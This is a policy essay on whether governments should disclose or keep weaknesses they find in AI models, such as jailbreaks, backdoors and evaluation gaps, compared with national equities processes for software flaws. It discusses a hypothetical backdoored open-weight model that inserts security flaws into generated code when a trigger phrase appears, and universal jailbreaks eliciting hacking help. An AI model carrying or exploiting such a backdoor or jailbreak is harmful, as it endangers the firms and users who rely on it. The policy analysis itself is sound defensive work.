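The simplest proposal came in 2021 from two Stanford policy researchers, Dempsey and Grotto, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*. They wanted organisations to extend their existing disclosure policies to AI models, algorithms and training data. A 2020 CISA directive already required federal agencies to publish such policies. Its definition of a vulnerability was broad enough to include AI, and they wanted the government to confirm this. Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, explained that people had treated AI as outside existing law for so long that many might not realise a general policy covered it.

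Dempsey and Grotto also saw that the comparison with software fails when nobody knows how to repair a model. In that case, giving its developer more time before publication may achieve nothing. They therefore expected organisations to concentrate on limiting the damage, and sometimes to withdraw a model or never deploy it. Their paper covers reports from outside researchers and sets the VEP aside in a footnote as a separate subject, so it gives an intelligence agency no guidance on a weakness the agency has found itself.

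Anthropic's 2023 *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a process in which AI developers tell each other about significant risks and ways of reducing them. It sets no deadlines and does not define a significant risk. Anthropic was piloting the process with other AI companies and promised to tell governments what it learned about running one. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. A closed group lets several companies prepare defences before attackers hear of a jailbreak, but developers outside the group may not be warned.

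Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The recipients would keep the details secret for a limited period while the developers worked on a fix. Afterwards the finder could publish, and the clearinghouse would release figures on how severe the jailbreaks were and how long each developer took to respond. The proposal is based on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

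Telling governments about a weakness at the same time as developers creates a problem if a recipient is an agency with a dual role. The agency would receive a working jailbreak while every affected model was still vulnerable to it. Unless the rules also barred recipients from using what they received, a system built for defence could supply an intelligence agency with short-lived but useful attacks.

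O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed a clearinghouse inside the US government after interviewing 66 experts. They wanted early warning of dangerous abilities in AI models, such as finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, as well as better handling of reports. Their scheme would catch many evaluation gaps, because an outside tester may notice an ability that the developer's own tests missed. It would work in this order:

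1. A developer, an outside tester or a government evaluator reports the ability to a central coordinator.
2. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and sends it to a working group of "defenders", led by an agency that knows the field.
3. The defenders check the finding and prepare countermeasures. The most serious cases go to the National Security Council.
4. The public learns about the ability after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

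By one estimate, a coordinator for reports of weaknesses in AI models would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies. People who report weaknesses would also need legal protection. For example, a tester who got a model to reveal nuclear secrets might break the law by receiving them.

In one hypothetical case, a company discovers during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The company tightens its security, and federal agencies help it use the model to find flaws and get them fixed. A year later an adversary builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed a similar plan in 2026, but patching is slow, so the scenario's ending looks optimistic.

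O'Brien and colleagues wanted an impartial coordinator and considered placing it in the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), CISA, an Energy Department office, or the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau now looks like a poor choice, because companies may hesitate to report a danger to the office whose export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. The NSA was not among the options, but an agency with a dual role could still join a working group as a defender and learn of a new ability long before the public did.

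Rules about early access matter too, because whoever tests a model first is well placed to find its weaknesses. In 2026 Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal by four Comcast employees for "Responsible Advanced Access". They argued that AI companies should not decide alone who gets early use of models that are good at hacking. They wanted public rules to settle who is eligible, what participants owe in return, the order of access, who coordinates the process, and who sets and enforces the terms, though the technical details could stay secret. Comcast has an interest in such rules because it would probably qualify for access under them, but the argument also applies to the government's own unpublished testing framework. Published terms of use could forbid early testers, including the NSA, from keeping the weaknesses they find.

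### The missing equities process

Nobody seems to have published a developed proposal for an equities process that covers AI models. In 2026, the security company Rapid7 called for updates to the VEP, but as part of reforms for handling software flaws that AI finds.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) comes closest to setting out rules for disclosing or keeping weaknesses in AI models. It appeared while Claude Fable 5 was offline and the government and Anthropic still disagreed about how serious the reported jailbreak was. It proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process to collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models, assess the risk and authorise public disclosure. The assessment would cover how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it works in long conversations and extended tasks, how dangerous the results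 are, and how many people could obtain it. The government could then respond in proportion to the risk, from having the developer block the jailbreak to cutting off public access to the model.

These questions would help a review board, but the CNAS proposal includes only defensive responses and does not cover what should happen if the NSA would rather keep a jailbreak. The NSA would also help receive and reproduce every report, so it would routinely collect working jailbreaks. The questions suit jailbreaks much better than backdoors or evaluation gaps.

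Official policy encourages disclosure in general terms, but neither the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 nor an earlier playbook from CISA (2025) forbids agencies from keeping vulnerabilities secret. The Action Plan told federal agencies to prioritise sharing information about AI vulnerabilities with the private sector, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It also proposed a national centre for sharing information about threats to AI, which had no timeline when Cybersecurity Dive described the plans. The CISA playbook invites developers and users to report AI security problems to the agency voluntarily.

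### The case for keeping some weaknesses

Armed forces have begun to treat AI as a target. The strategy of China's Cyberspace Force, formed in April 2024, is to disable an enemy's decision-making networks before and during a war, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and AI systems are now part of those networks. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence site, argued that Australia should focus on countering its adversaries' AI. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, has called "counter-AI" possibly the most important front in the competition over AI. A state that disclosed every weakness it found would lose some of its means of fighting back against a rival that disclosed nothing.

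Disclosure also protects users only if the developer fixes the weakness, and some foreign developers may never fix one that an American agency reports. A foreign army's targeting system may have no American users, in which case disclosure would only help an adversary repair its weapon. Similarly, the NSA could attack Soviet radios during the Cold War without endangering American ones. Supporters of keeping weaknesses secret can also argue that making a targeting system fail may kill fewer people than bombing the building that houses it.

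This is a good argument for a weakness that affects only a foreign military system. But an agency cannot tell whether other systems share the weakness just by checking who uses the foreign one. Dempsey and Grotto pointed out that one attack may work on several models. A method that confuses a Chinese image-recognition system could also confuse an American one that learned from similar pictures. Before keeping the method secret, the agency would have to test it on models its own country depends on. It could then quietly protect the military's models, but it could not protect those of thousands of private companies without telling many people.

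The advantage may also be brief. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt) cites estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, and a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities double every four months. With models changing this quickly, a jailbreak that works on a foreign system today may not work on its replacement, though a backdoor may last longer.

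### The case for disclosure by default

Most of the weaknesses an agency finds probably also exist outside a foreign army's own system, because governments increasingly buy the same models as everyone else. US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations, is testing commercial AI and building systems that let its staff switch between models, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Its AI officer said this flexibility extends to models developed outside the United States. An agency that keeps a weakness in a commercial model secret may therefore leave its own country's hospitals and armed forces exposed.

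The harm is also hard to estimate, because a weakness can spread into products whose buyers do not know which model they use. An agency deciding to keep a flaw in a version of Windows can find out roughly who runs it, but with an AI model it may not be able to identify all the affected products, let alone count their users.

Also, a wider range of people might exploit a jailbreak than can use a typical zero-day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram has been training its members in jailbreaking. Such groups do not need an exploit stolen from a government if they can find a similar jailbreak by trial and error.

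These are reasons to make disclosure the default and require an agency to justify each exception. They don't justify disclosing everything to everyone, and a weakness in a foreign weapon could still qualify as an exception. The agency should have to show that keeping the weakness secret would leave people in its own country no worse off, which it often cannot do for a model in general use.

### Three hypothetical cases

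A simple comparison helps to show when secrecy is worth its cost. Over a given period, an agency has a case for keeping a weakness secret only if

*G* > *p* × *H* × *f*

*G* is what the agency gains from secrecy, *p* is the chance that somebody else uses the weakness or that it causes harm by itself, *H* is the resulting harm, and *f* is the share of that harm that disclosure would prevent. Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and *H* is 100 units. If a developer can block a jailbreak for nearly all users, *f* might be 0.9, and disclosure would prevent 45 units of expected harm. If criminals run their own copies of the model and will never install a fix, *f* might be 0.1, and disclosure would prevent only 5 units. Publishing an attack before anyone can defend against it could make *f* negative.

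Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and the agency that wants to exploit the weakness will usually be the one estimating *G*. Still, the comparison shows why the same rule gives different answers in these three imagined cases:

| | Jailbreak of a popular American model | Backdoor in a foreign open-weight model | Gap in the government's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed? | Anyone an attacker could harm with the model's help | Domestic firms that run the model or products built from it | Everyone who relies on the results |
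| Who can fix it? | The developer, though perhaps only partly | Users, by replacing the model | The agencies that run the test, then the developers |
| How soon will others find it? | Probably within days or weeks | Whoever planted it already knows; others may take years | Anyone could stumble on the missed ability at any time |
| What does secrecy gain? | Usually little | Possibly access to a rival's systems | It hides what the test cannot detect |
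| Whom to tell first | The developer | The users most at risk | Everyone who relies on the results |

Suppose NSA testers find a universal jailbreak that gets a popular American model to give detailed help with hacking. Hackers could use that help against people who have never used the model. Because the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can add a filter for every customer at once. Others may find the jailbreak soon, because many people are looking. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

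The agency would gain little from keeping a jailbreak secret, since the developer might supply a less restricted version of the model and could notice the jailbreak in use. The jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 would have been even less useful. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same software flaws and all could reproduce the one working demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the incident, but CAISI's researchers also judged the model's safeguards extremely strong.

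The agency should therefore tell the developer at once, and then any other developer whose model has the same weakness. A foreign ministry's use of the model would make secrecy more valuable, but probably not enough to justify leaving the jailbreak available to everyone else.

**The backdoor.** Now suppose the agency discovers that a foreign open-weight model inserts security flaws into the code it writes whenever a certain phrase appears. A rival's military contractors use the model, but so do several hundred American firms. *p* is high from the start, because whoever planted the backdoor knows about it and may already be using it. The secret could also be very valuable, because the agency might use the phrase to get into the contractors' systems.

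Telling a model's maker about a backdoor may be the wrong first step. The maker might have planted it, and even an honest maker could not repair copies people had already downloaded. A Chinese maker might also have to report the weakness to its government within 48 hours, if China's rule on software vulnerabilities applies to AI models. Users can protect themselves by switching to another model.

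The best answer is to warn the operators of the most important systems about the backdoor immediately and everyone else soon afterwards, even though the rival will find out too. A delay of days could be reasonable if the agency needed to find out who was using the backdoor, but keeping it secret for months would leave American firms open to an attacker who could already use it. The agency could instead keep the backdoor secret and advise American firms to avoid the model without explaining why, as the VEP's charter allows for software flaws. But a general warning about foreign AI would be easy to ignore, and a specific one to several hundred firms would probably leak.

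If the rival's contractors were the model's only users, and no domestic firm or agency used anything built from it, *H* would be close to zero at home, and keeping the weakness secret would be defensible.

**The gap in the test.** Suppose the NSA learns that the government's classified benchmark misses a model's ability to attack the control systems of power stations. The model fell below the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and its developer released it. Officials and companies may treat it as less dangerous than it is. An attacker could discover the ability just by using the model, without knowing that the test exists. So for an evaluation gap, *p* depends little on whether others discover the mistake in the test.

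Keeping a flaw in a benchmark secret has some defensive value, because publishing exactly what the benchmark misses would show adversaries what the government cannot detect. Secrecy could also help the agency exploit an ability that others had overlooked, or spare it embarrassment. None of these reasons justifies letting people rely on a result the agency knows is wrong. The agencies that maintain the benchmark should correct it, retest earlier models, and tell the developers and everyone else who received the results that they are no longer valid, though the test questions can stay classified. This case needs the firmest rule because the agency that would have to admit the mistake is best able to hide it.

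### Telling only the developer

In the first case, the agency tells the developer about the jailbreak but keeps the details from the public. This falls between stockpiling and full disclosure, because the company that can act on the jailbreak knows about it but the model's users and possible victims don't. It is usually the best first step for a dangerous jailbreak of a model on a company's own servers. An attacker could use the details straight away, whereas a hospital's technicians could do little with them because they cannot install a fix themselves.

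Private disclosure works only if the developer acts. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several leading developers. He and Barton-Cooper report that the companies listen but dispute the severity of the findings and set their own timetables for fixes. A company may also fear that a written record of a known danger would help someone sue it for negligence. An intelligence agency has more influence than a nonprofit, but it could use that influence to ask for a slower fix. The company would have some reason to agree, because the NSA also decides which of the company's models need early review. No public evidence shows that this has happened.

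Developers also have good reason to be wary of reports reaching the government. The Fable 5 jailbreak led to export controls within days, and nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse them, according to Axios. If a minor weakness can take a model offline, developers will be less willing to discuss the next one openly. A shared severity scale, such as the one Anthropic has drafted, would help companies and officials agree on which cases justify a strong response.

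Telling the developer could reduce outside control over the agency, because the VEP's board does not review flaws that the maker already knows about. The agency could keep using a jailbreak against foreign targets until the developer blocked it, and truthfully say it had disclosed the weakness. A rule for AI should therefore treat telling the developer about a weakness and no longer exploiting it as separate decisions. After notifying the developer, the agency should need new permission for any further use except testing the fix.

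The rule would also need a deadline for giving the public a general account of the weakness. If the countdown starts only when the developer finds a complete fix, it may never start, as Dempsey and Grotto's objection to waiting implies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers publish a general account after a fix or after a set period, whichever suits the case. In a public notice, the government could name the affected models, describe the kind of harm and tell users what to do, without revealing the method. The period could be short for a jailbreak that others are likely to find and longer if even a general account would reveal the method.

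For the backdoor in the second case, the agency would need to tell the firms running the model at the same time as the developer. An honest developer could publish a clean version within a day, but those firms would have no reason to replace the old one until somebody told them about the backdoor.

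## How other countries divide the two roles

No government appears to have published rules on when to disclose a weakness in an AI model and when to keep it for spying. Several have published such rules for software flaws, which would be the natural starting point for AI rules. The countries differ most in where they put their cyber defenders. Britain, Canada and Australia, like the United States, keep them inside the agency that intercepts foreign communications. France and Germany put them in separate agencies. China also separates defense from spying, but it makes companies report flaws so quickly that its spies may learn of them before a patch exists.

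### Britain's equities process

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is Britain's signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and the public on cyber defence, has been part of it since 2016. In an announcement with the NCSC, GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find" and published its procedure for deciding which ones to disclose, the Equities Process.

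A fuller official description comes from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), a body led by a senior judge that oversees the use of surveillance powers. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, GCHQ always starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. Up to three groups then consider a flaw:

1. The Equities Technical Panel, made up of experts from the intelligence agencies, examines it. The panel also includes experts from the Ministry of Defence, as IPCO noted in its 2018 report.
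2. The Equity Board decides. Other departments send representatives "as required". The chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, who answers in that role to the NCSC's chief executive.
3. The Equities Oversight Committee, which the NCSC's chief executive chairs, checks that the process is working and can take cases that the board passes up to it.

GCHQ reviews each decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence emerges, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

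This gives the defenders more formal power than they have in the American VEP, whose secretariat is in the NSA. But the NCSC's chief executive reports to the director of GCHQ, who is also responsible for spying. The American board has permanent seats for departments such as Commerce and Treasury, whereas in Britain nobody outside the intelligence agencies is guaranteed one. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication of the process but objected to this, and asked in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* for representatives of industry and non-governmental organisations.

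Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended the arrangement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argued that if the NCSC left GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would be much less likely to see them or influence what happened to them. The VEP shows that departments outside the spy agency can have a vote. But they can vote only on the flaws that agencies submit, which supports part of Levy's point.

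In one known case, the British system disclosed a very dangerous flaw that GCHQ's hackers would probably have found useful. In May 2019 Microsoft fixed BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let an attack spread by itself, as WannaCry had, and credited the NCSC with reporting it. The public cannot tell how many similar flaws GCHQ has kept.

### Outside review in Britain

IPCO at first oversaw the process only because GCHQ's director had asked it to. According to IPCO's *The Equities Process*, regulations that came into force on 8 December 2022 gave this oversight a legal basis, so it no longer depends on GCHQ's invitation.

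In 2019 IPCO inspectors visited GCHQ twice and watched a meeting of the Equity Board. They saw evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time. If an agency keeps 100 flaws, for example, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being found by someone else within a year, the chance that others will find at least one of them in that year is over 99 per cent (1 − 0.95^100). A board that judges flaws one at a time can therefore build up a total risk that it would not have accepted in a single decision.

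IPCO also wanted ministers to have better oversight. It expected GCHQ to send the Foreign Secretary an annual report on the process, and pointed out that the Foreign Secretary has a legal duty to consider the public interest in secure telecommunications. The Foreign Secretary would find that hard without knowing which flaws GCHQ is keeping.

Legal powers help the reviewers get information. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes a dispute, unrelated to software flaws, in which the Foreign Secretary refused to show IPCO certain documents. The next Foreign Secretary released them after the commissioner formally requested them under his powers to compel disclosure.

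IPCO's funding is a weaker point. It listed the Equities Process among several duties it had taken on without extra money. Its 2025/26 budget was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before, and it warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.

The same report raises doubt about whether GCHQ could store a stockpile safely. In 2023, IPCO asked GCHQ and the domestic security service MI5 to check their removable devices, such as memory sticks and laptops, and both found a considerable number missing. Some might have held top-secret material, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN. Nothing indicates that any held exploits, but the theft of EternalBlue showed that the safety of a retained flaw depends on how securely an agency stores it.

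### Canada and Australia

Canada's Communications Security Establishment also has both missions. Under its published framework, a panel of experts assesses each flaw and sends a recommendation to a review board. Two senior officials co-chair the board, one from the defensive Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and one from signals intelligence. The federal police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service also sit on the board. It decides by consensus, so the intelligence side cannot outvote the defensive side. If the board cannot agree, the decision goes to the heads of the two branches and, if they cannot agree, to the agency's chief, who is responsible for both.

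The Canadian rules cover flaws the agency has "otherwise obtained" as well as those it discovers. As written, they would send a flaw bought from a broker to the board, whereas American agencies can keep some purchased flaws out of the VEP. When a flaw comes from an ally, the board considers whether the ally has already assessed it. This avoids repeating work, but it could let one country's decision to keep a flaw influence several others.

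If CSE keeps a flaw, it can install protections on government systems and critical infrastructure. These protections reduce the danger to the state more than to small businesses, which might never receive them. However, the framework requires the board to consider products widely used in Canada and to review each retained flaw every twelve months.

The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent body with access to classified papers, began examining the framework in September 2023. The letters announcing the review, in NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment's Equities Management Framework* (2025), allowed for interviews and inspections of technical systems. By July 2025 NSIRA had submitted the review but published only those letters. NSIRA complained in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that departments demanded excessive redactions in every file when it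 consulted them about releasing information.

Australia's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), contains the Australian Cyber Security Centre and also carries out cyberattacks in support of the armed forces. ASD's *Responsible Release Principles for Cyber Security Vulnerabilities* (2022) allow it to keep a flaw secret only if the national interest in secrecy "strongly outweighs" the interest in disclosure. Under the principles, technical experts consider the flaw first, and any recommendation to keep it secret goes to a board of senior managers.

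Australia's ASD promises to disclose a flaw if it judges that a malicious actor is likely to discover and exploit it. Nothing in the American charter is as firm, since the VEP's board only has to weigh that likelihood against the value of the intelligence. As AI makes rediscovery more likely, the Australian rule should lead to more disclosures without being changed, though ASD itself estimates the likelihood.

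Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official, can review all of these decisions. ASD sends the Inspector-General an annual report on them and a copy to the Minister for Defence. The principles do not provide for a public version.

### France's separate agency

France's National Cybersecurity Agency, ANSSI, has no foreign intelligence mission. It belongs to a secretariat for defence and national security that answers to the prime minister. The main foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, answers to the armed forces minister. A 2018 government review presented this separation of defence from attack as a feature of the French model.

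A company that reports a flaw to ANSSI is therefore telling an agency that gains nothing from leaving it open. This has mattered more since a 2023 law required software makers to notify ANSSI of significant flaws in their products. But ANSSI shares information about cyberattacks with the intelligence services and the military cyber command, and France has not published a procedure for deciding whether these bodies may use a flaw.

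France also has not explained how the DGSE decides what to do with the flaws it finds. ANSSI may have no say over them, which is what Levy predicted would happen to the NCSC if it left GCHQ. The French arrangement gives ANSSI a clearer purpose but, as far as the public can see, no control over the DGSE's stockpile.

### The German dispute over BSI

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, grew out of the cipher office of the foreign intelligence service, the BND, and became a separate agency in 1991. The BSI answers to the Interior Ministry and the BND to the Chancellery. However, the Interior Ministry also oversees the federal criminal police and the domestic intelligence service, the BfV, both of which have reasons to want access to suspects' phones and computers. The same minister therefore oversees both the BSI, which defends against flaws, and some of the agencies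 that want to exploit them.

In a statement to the German federal parliament, BSI argued for more independence. It advises the government, parliament and the courts on security, and protects the systems of courts whose independence the constitution guarantees. Its earlier dealings with the police had also damaged trust. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal documents indicating that BSI had helped the federal police develop surveillance software.

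In June 2021, in a case about police surveillance in Baden-Württemberg, Germany's Constitutional Court held that the state has a duty to help protect people's computers from outside attack. The court did not require police to report every unknown flaw they could use, but it said the law must ensure that they weigh the danger to other users against the benefit of keeping the flaw open. Later that year, a new coalition government went further, promising that the state would neither buy flaws nor keep them open, and that a more independent BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, would lead efforts to get them fixed. The coalition collapsed in 2024 without putting these promises into law.

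The next government moved in the other direction. In August 2026 the cabinet approved a reform of the intelligence services that would give BSI a general duty to pass information to the BND, according to *BND Reform* (2026) by eco, an association of internet companies. eco said BSI "must not become a supplier of vulnerabilities". Its board member Klaus Landefeld argued that people who report a flaw must be able to trust the state to close it without first considering how to use it. He said that when defenders have only hours to act, the state should patch the flaw rather than use it to gain access.

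The government argued that Germany could not keep relying on its allies. Hausding (2026), in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, reports that Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, wanted the service to be able to shut down servers used by foreign state hackers. Passing flaws to the BND could also help defence, since an agency that watches those hackers might recognise a flaw they were already exploiting. A rule that allowed flaws to be passed on only for defence would forbid the BND to use them for its own break-ins.

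eco criticised the August draft, and the Bundestag may have changed the clause on BSI before it passed the reform on 13 November. According to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), the BfV may now extract data from devices, monitor encrypted communications and search computers remotely. These methods often depend on unpatched flaws, so the new powers increase the state's interest in such flaws whether or not the clause changed.

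### China's 48-hour rule

China's September 2021 rule requires companies to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. It also restricts publication before a patch is ready and forbids giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The Chinese government can therefore know about a flaw while most foreign defenders do not.

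A case in December 2021 showed that companies were expected to put the ministry first. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud had found Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used free software, and had followed international custom by reporting it to the foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because, according to Chinese press reports, the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

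The Ministry of State Security can learn of flaws through the route that Cary and Del Rosso traced from these reports, and also through a separate national vulnerability database that one of its bureaus runs. In 2017 the American security company Recorded Future found that this database was unusually slow to publish some serious flaws that Chinese hackers were exploiting. The company later reported that someone had changed the publication dates to hide the delays.

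Another example predates the rule. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that American officials had linked spying on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, to an iPhone exploit that won at China's 2018 Tianfu Cup hacking contest. The spying took place before Apple issued a fix. This evidence shows that the security ministry has the access and the motive to exploit flaws that companies report, but it doesn't prove that the ministry does so routinely. China has published no rule that stops the ministry from doing so, nor any outside review that would reveal abuse.

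### The EU's reporting duty

The EU reporting duty that began in September 2026 comes from the Cyber Resilience Act. Unlike China's rule, it covers only flaws that a malicious actor is already exploiting. The manufacturer must send three reports:

- An early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation. It needs little technical detail.
- A fuller notification within 72 hours, describing the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any steps that users can take.
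- A final report no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available.

The reports go through a single platform to ENISA and to a national computer security team. That team normally passes them to teams in other countries where the product is sold, but can delay doing so for security reasons.

The restriction to exploited flaws makes the European collection less useful to spies than the Chinese one. An agency that has secretly found a flaw does not have to disclose it, and a flaw that criminals already know cannot be NOBUS. The reporting duty may also expose an agency's operations, because a manufacturer that detects an attack often cannot tell whether a criminal or a government is behind it.

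But a known attack still works on every computer that lacks the patch, so the experts' warning that spies might misuse the pooled reports has some basis. The final law relies mainly on limiting how the reports circulate. How well this works will depend partly on where each country puts its national team. Germany's team is in BSI, so if BSI has to tell the BND about flaws, a company's report under a European safety law could reach a spy service. Sweden moved its national cybersecurity centre into its signals intelligence agency in 2024.

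The duty will cover few weaknesses in AI models. It can apply to a model built into a product, but generally not to a chatbot that people use only through a website.

### Who tests AI models

Britain keeps its main AI tester outside GCHQ. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no spying mission and has reported jailbreaks to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it similar to CAISI, the American civilian tester. It still has close links to the intelligence agencies. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute, and the institute works with the NCSC on the security of AI models.

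Those links could bring a jailbreak into the Equities Process. IPCO uses "equity" to mean a vulnerability known to GCHQ, and notes that analysts elsewhere in government may find such flaws. If the institute told GCHQ about a jailbreak, GCHQ could therefore treat it as an equity, to be kept secret or disclosed. No published rule requires the institute to tell the developer first or forbids GCHQ to use what the institute finds. The institute's need for developers' cooperation is probably a stronger protection, because a company could refuse further access if it saw its model's weakness used for spying.

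Canada and Australia also have AI safety institutes in their industry departments, separate from their signals intelligence agencies. Canada's equities rules would fit AI badly because they define a vulnerability as a weakness that gives an "unauthorized user" access to a system in a way that affects its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot may be an authorised user with a paid account, so the jailbreak may not qualify. A backdoor might meet the definition, but a gap in a test almost certainly would not.

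France announced its AI evaluation institute, INESIA, in 2025 as a partnership between ANSSI and several public research and testing bodies. The secretariat that contains ANSSI helps to run INESIA, so the institute is close to the defenders and separate from the DGSE. In Germany, BSI studies attacks on AI models and advises on defences, so the dispute over its duty to share could extend to AI. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and has no intelligence arm.

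In China, the internet regulator requires security assessments of public chatbots, and a research academy under the industry ministry tests models for safety. That ministry also receives the reports of software flaws that are due within 48 hours. If a tester's findings followed the same route as those reports, they could reach the Ministry of State Security, but there is no public evidence that they do.

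### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares the countries' formal arrangements because too few outcome data exist to rank the countries by how well they protect the public. A ranking would require at least the number of flaws each agency found and kept, how long it kept them, and how often somebody else exploited them in the meantime. The United States has released only a single count of 39 disclosures, which omits the flaws the government kept, and the other countries have released even less.

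| Country | Who finds or receives flaws | Who decides whether to keep them | Who reviews the decisions | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | GCHQ, including the NCSC | Equity Board, usually with an NCSC chair | IPCO | The process and some inspection findings |
| Canada | CSE, including its Cyber Centre | Board with joint chairs from defence and spying | NSIRA and a committee of parliamentarians | The full framework, but no review findings as of July 2025 |
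| Australia | ASD, including its Cyber Security Centre | Board of ASD's senior managers | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | The principles and an outline of the process |
| France | ANSSI and, separately, the intelligence services | Not public | No known review of these decisions | Makers' duty to report to ANSSI |
| Germany | BSI and, separately, the police and intelligence services | No common procedure published before the 2026 reform | Courts and an oversight council review surveillance powers | The laws and the 2021 court ruling |
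| China | Industry ministry and Ministry of State Security | Not public | No known independent review | Companies' duty to report |

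## Proposals to separate exploiting from securing

Germany took its cyber defenders out of its foreign intelligence service in 1991. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), the December 2013 report of an official American panel called the President's Review Group, proposed something similar among its 46 recommendations. Morell was a former deputy director of the CIA, so the proposal did not come only from the agencies' usual critics.

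### What the Review Group wanted

The President's Review Group thought the NSA should collect foreign intelligence and give up most of its other work. It doubted that anyone starting from "a blank slate" would create the agency as it stood. The group recommended turning the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive arm, into a separate Defense Information Assurance Agency. It also wanted the Senate to confirm the NSA's director and asked the president to consider a civilian for the job.

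*NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, reprinted the Review Group's reasons for separating the two roles. The group argued that spies are reluctant to patch a flaw they can use, and that managers give more attention to successful break-ins than to defensive work. It added that protecting military communications was a shrinking part of the job of the NSA directorate responsible for security. More of the directorate's work now helped civilian agencies and private companies, which the group did not consider the business of a foreign intelligence service. A separate agency might also regain those companies' trust.

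The proposal was a compromise. The group would have preferred to move the defenders to the Department of Homeland Security, but it expected Congress to resist taking them out of the defence budget. A new agency inside the Defense Department would still have answered to the same secretary as the NSA. The conflict would therefore have moved up to the secretary, but the defenders would have had their own agency head to argue for them.

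### How the NSA reorganised instead

President Obama did not adopt the proposal. In February 2016 the NSA instead announced NSA21, a two-year reorganisation that merged its signals intelligence and defensive directorates into a single Directorate of Operations (NSA, 2016). The director, Admiral Michael Rogers, said this would consolidate talent and get the most out of the agency's resources. According to *NSA Plans Controversial Restructure* (Hackett, 2016), he had complained a month earlier that the agency had created two "cylinders of excellence" and then "built walls of granite between them".

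Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supported closer integration because a flaw that needs patching at home can often be used to spy abroad, and he wanted the people working on the same flaws to work together. The Review Group had recognized the same overlap but recommended separation because it worried about whose view would prevail when those people disagreed.

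The Washington Post put the NSA's defensive directorate at about 3,000 people and its spying side at about eight times as many, though the historian Matthew Aid thought the ratio was closer to two to one. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director, accepted in CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense* that a much larger unit could overwhelm a smaller one, but argued that the merger would make the spies answerable for defence as well. Michael Hayden had kept the two sides apart when he reorganised the agency in 2000 because, he told the Post, he needed an organisation that "was, and was seen to be, committed to defense".

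The merger does not seem to have helped the defenders as Inglis had hoped. In July 2019 Rogers's successor, General Paul Nakasone, announced a new Cybersecurity Directorate and said the agency had lost its emphasis on cybersecurity because of its recent reorganisations, according to SecurityWeek's *NSA Forms Cybersecurity Directorate to Redefine Cybersecurity Mission*. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the new directorate opened that October and in effect replaced the one NSA21 had abolished. Its head, Anne Neuberger, reported directly to Nakasone.

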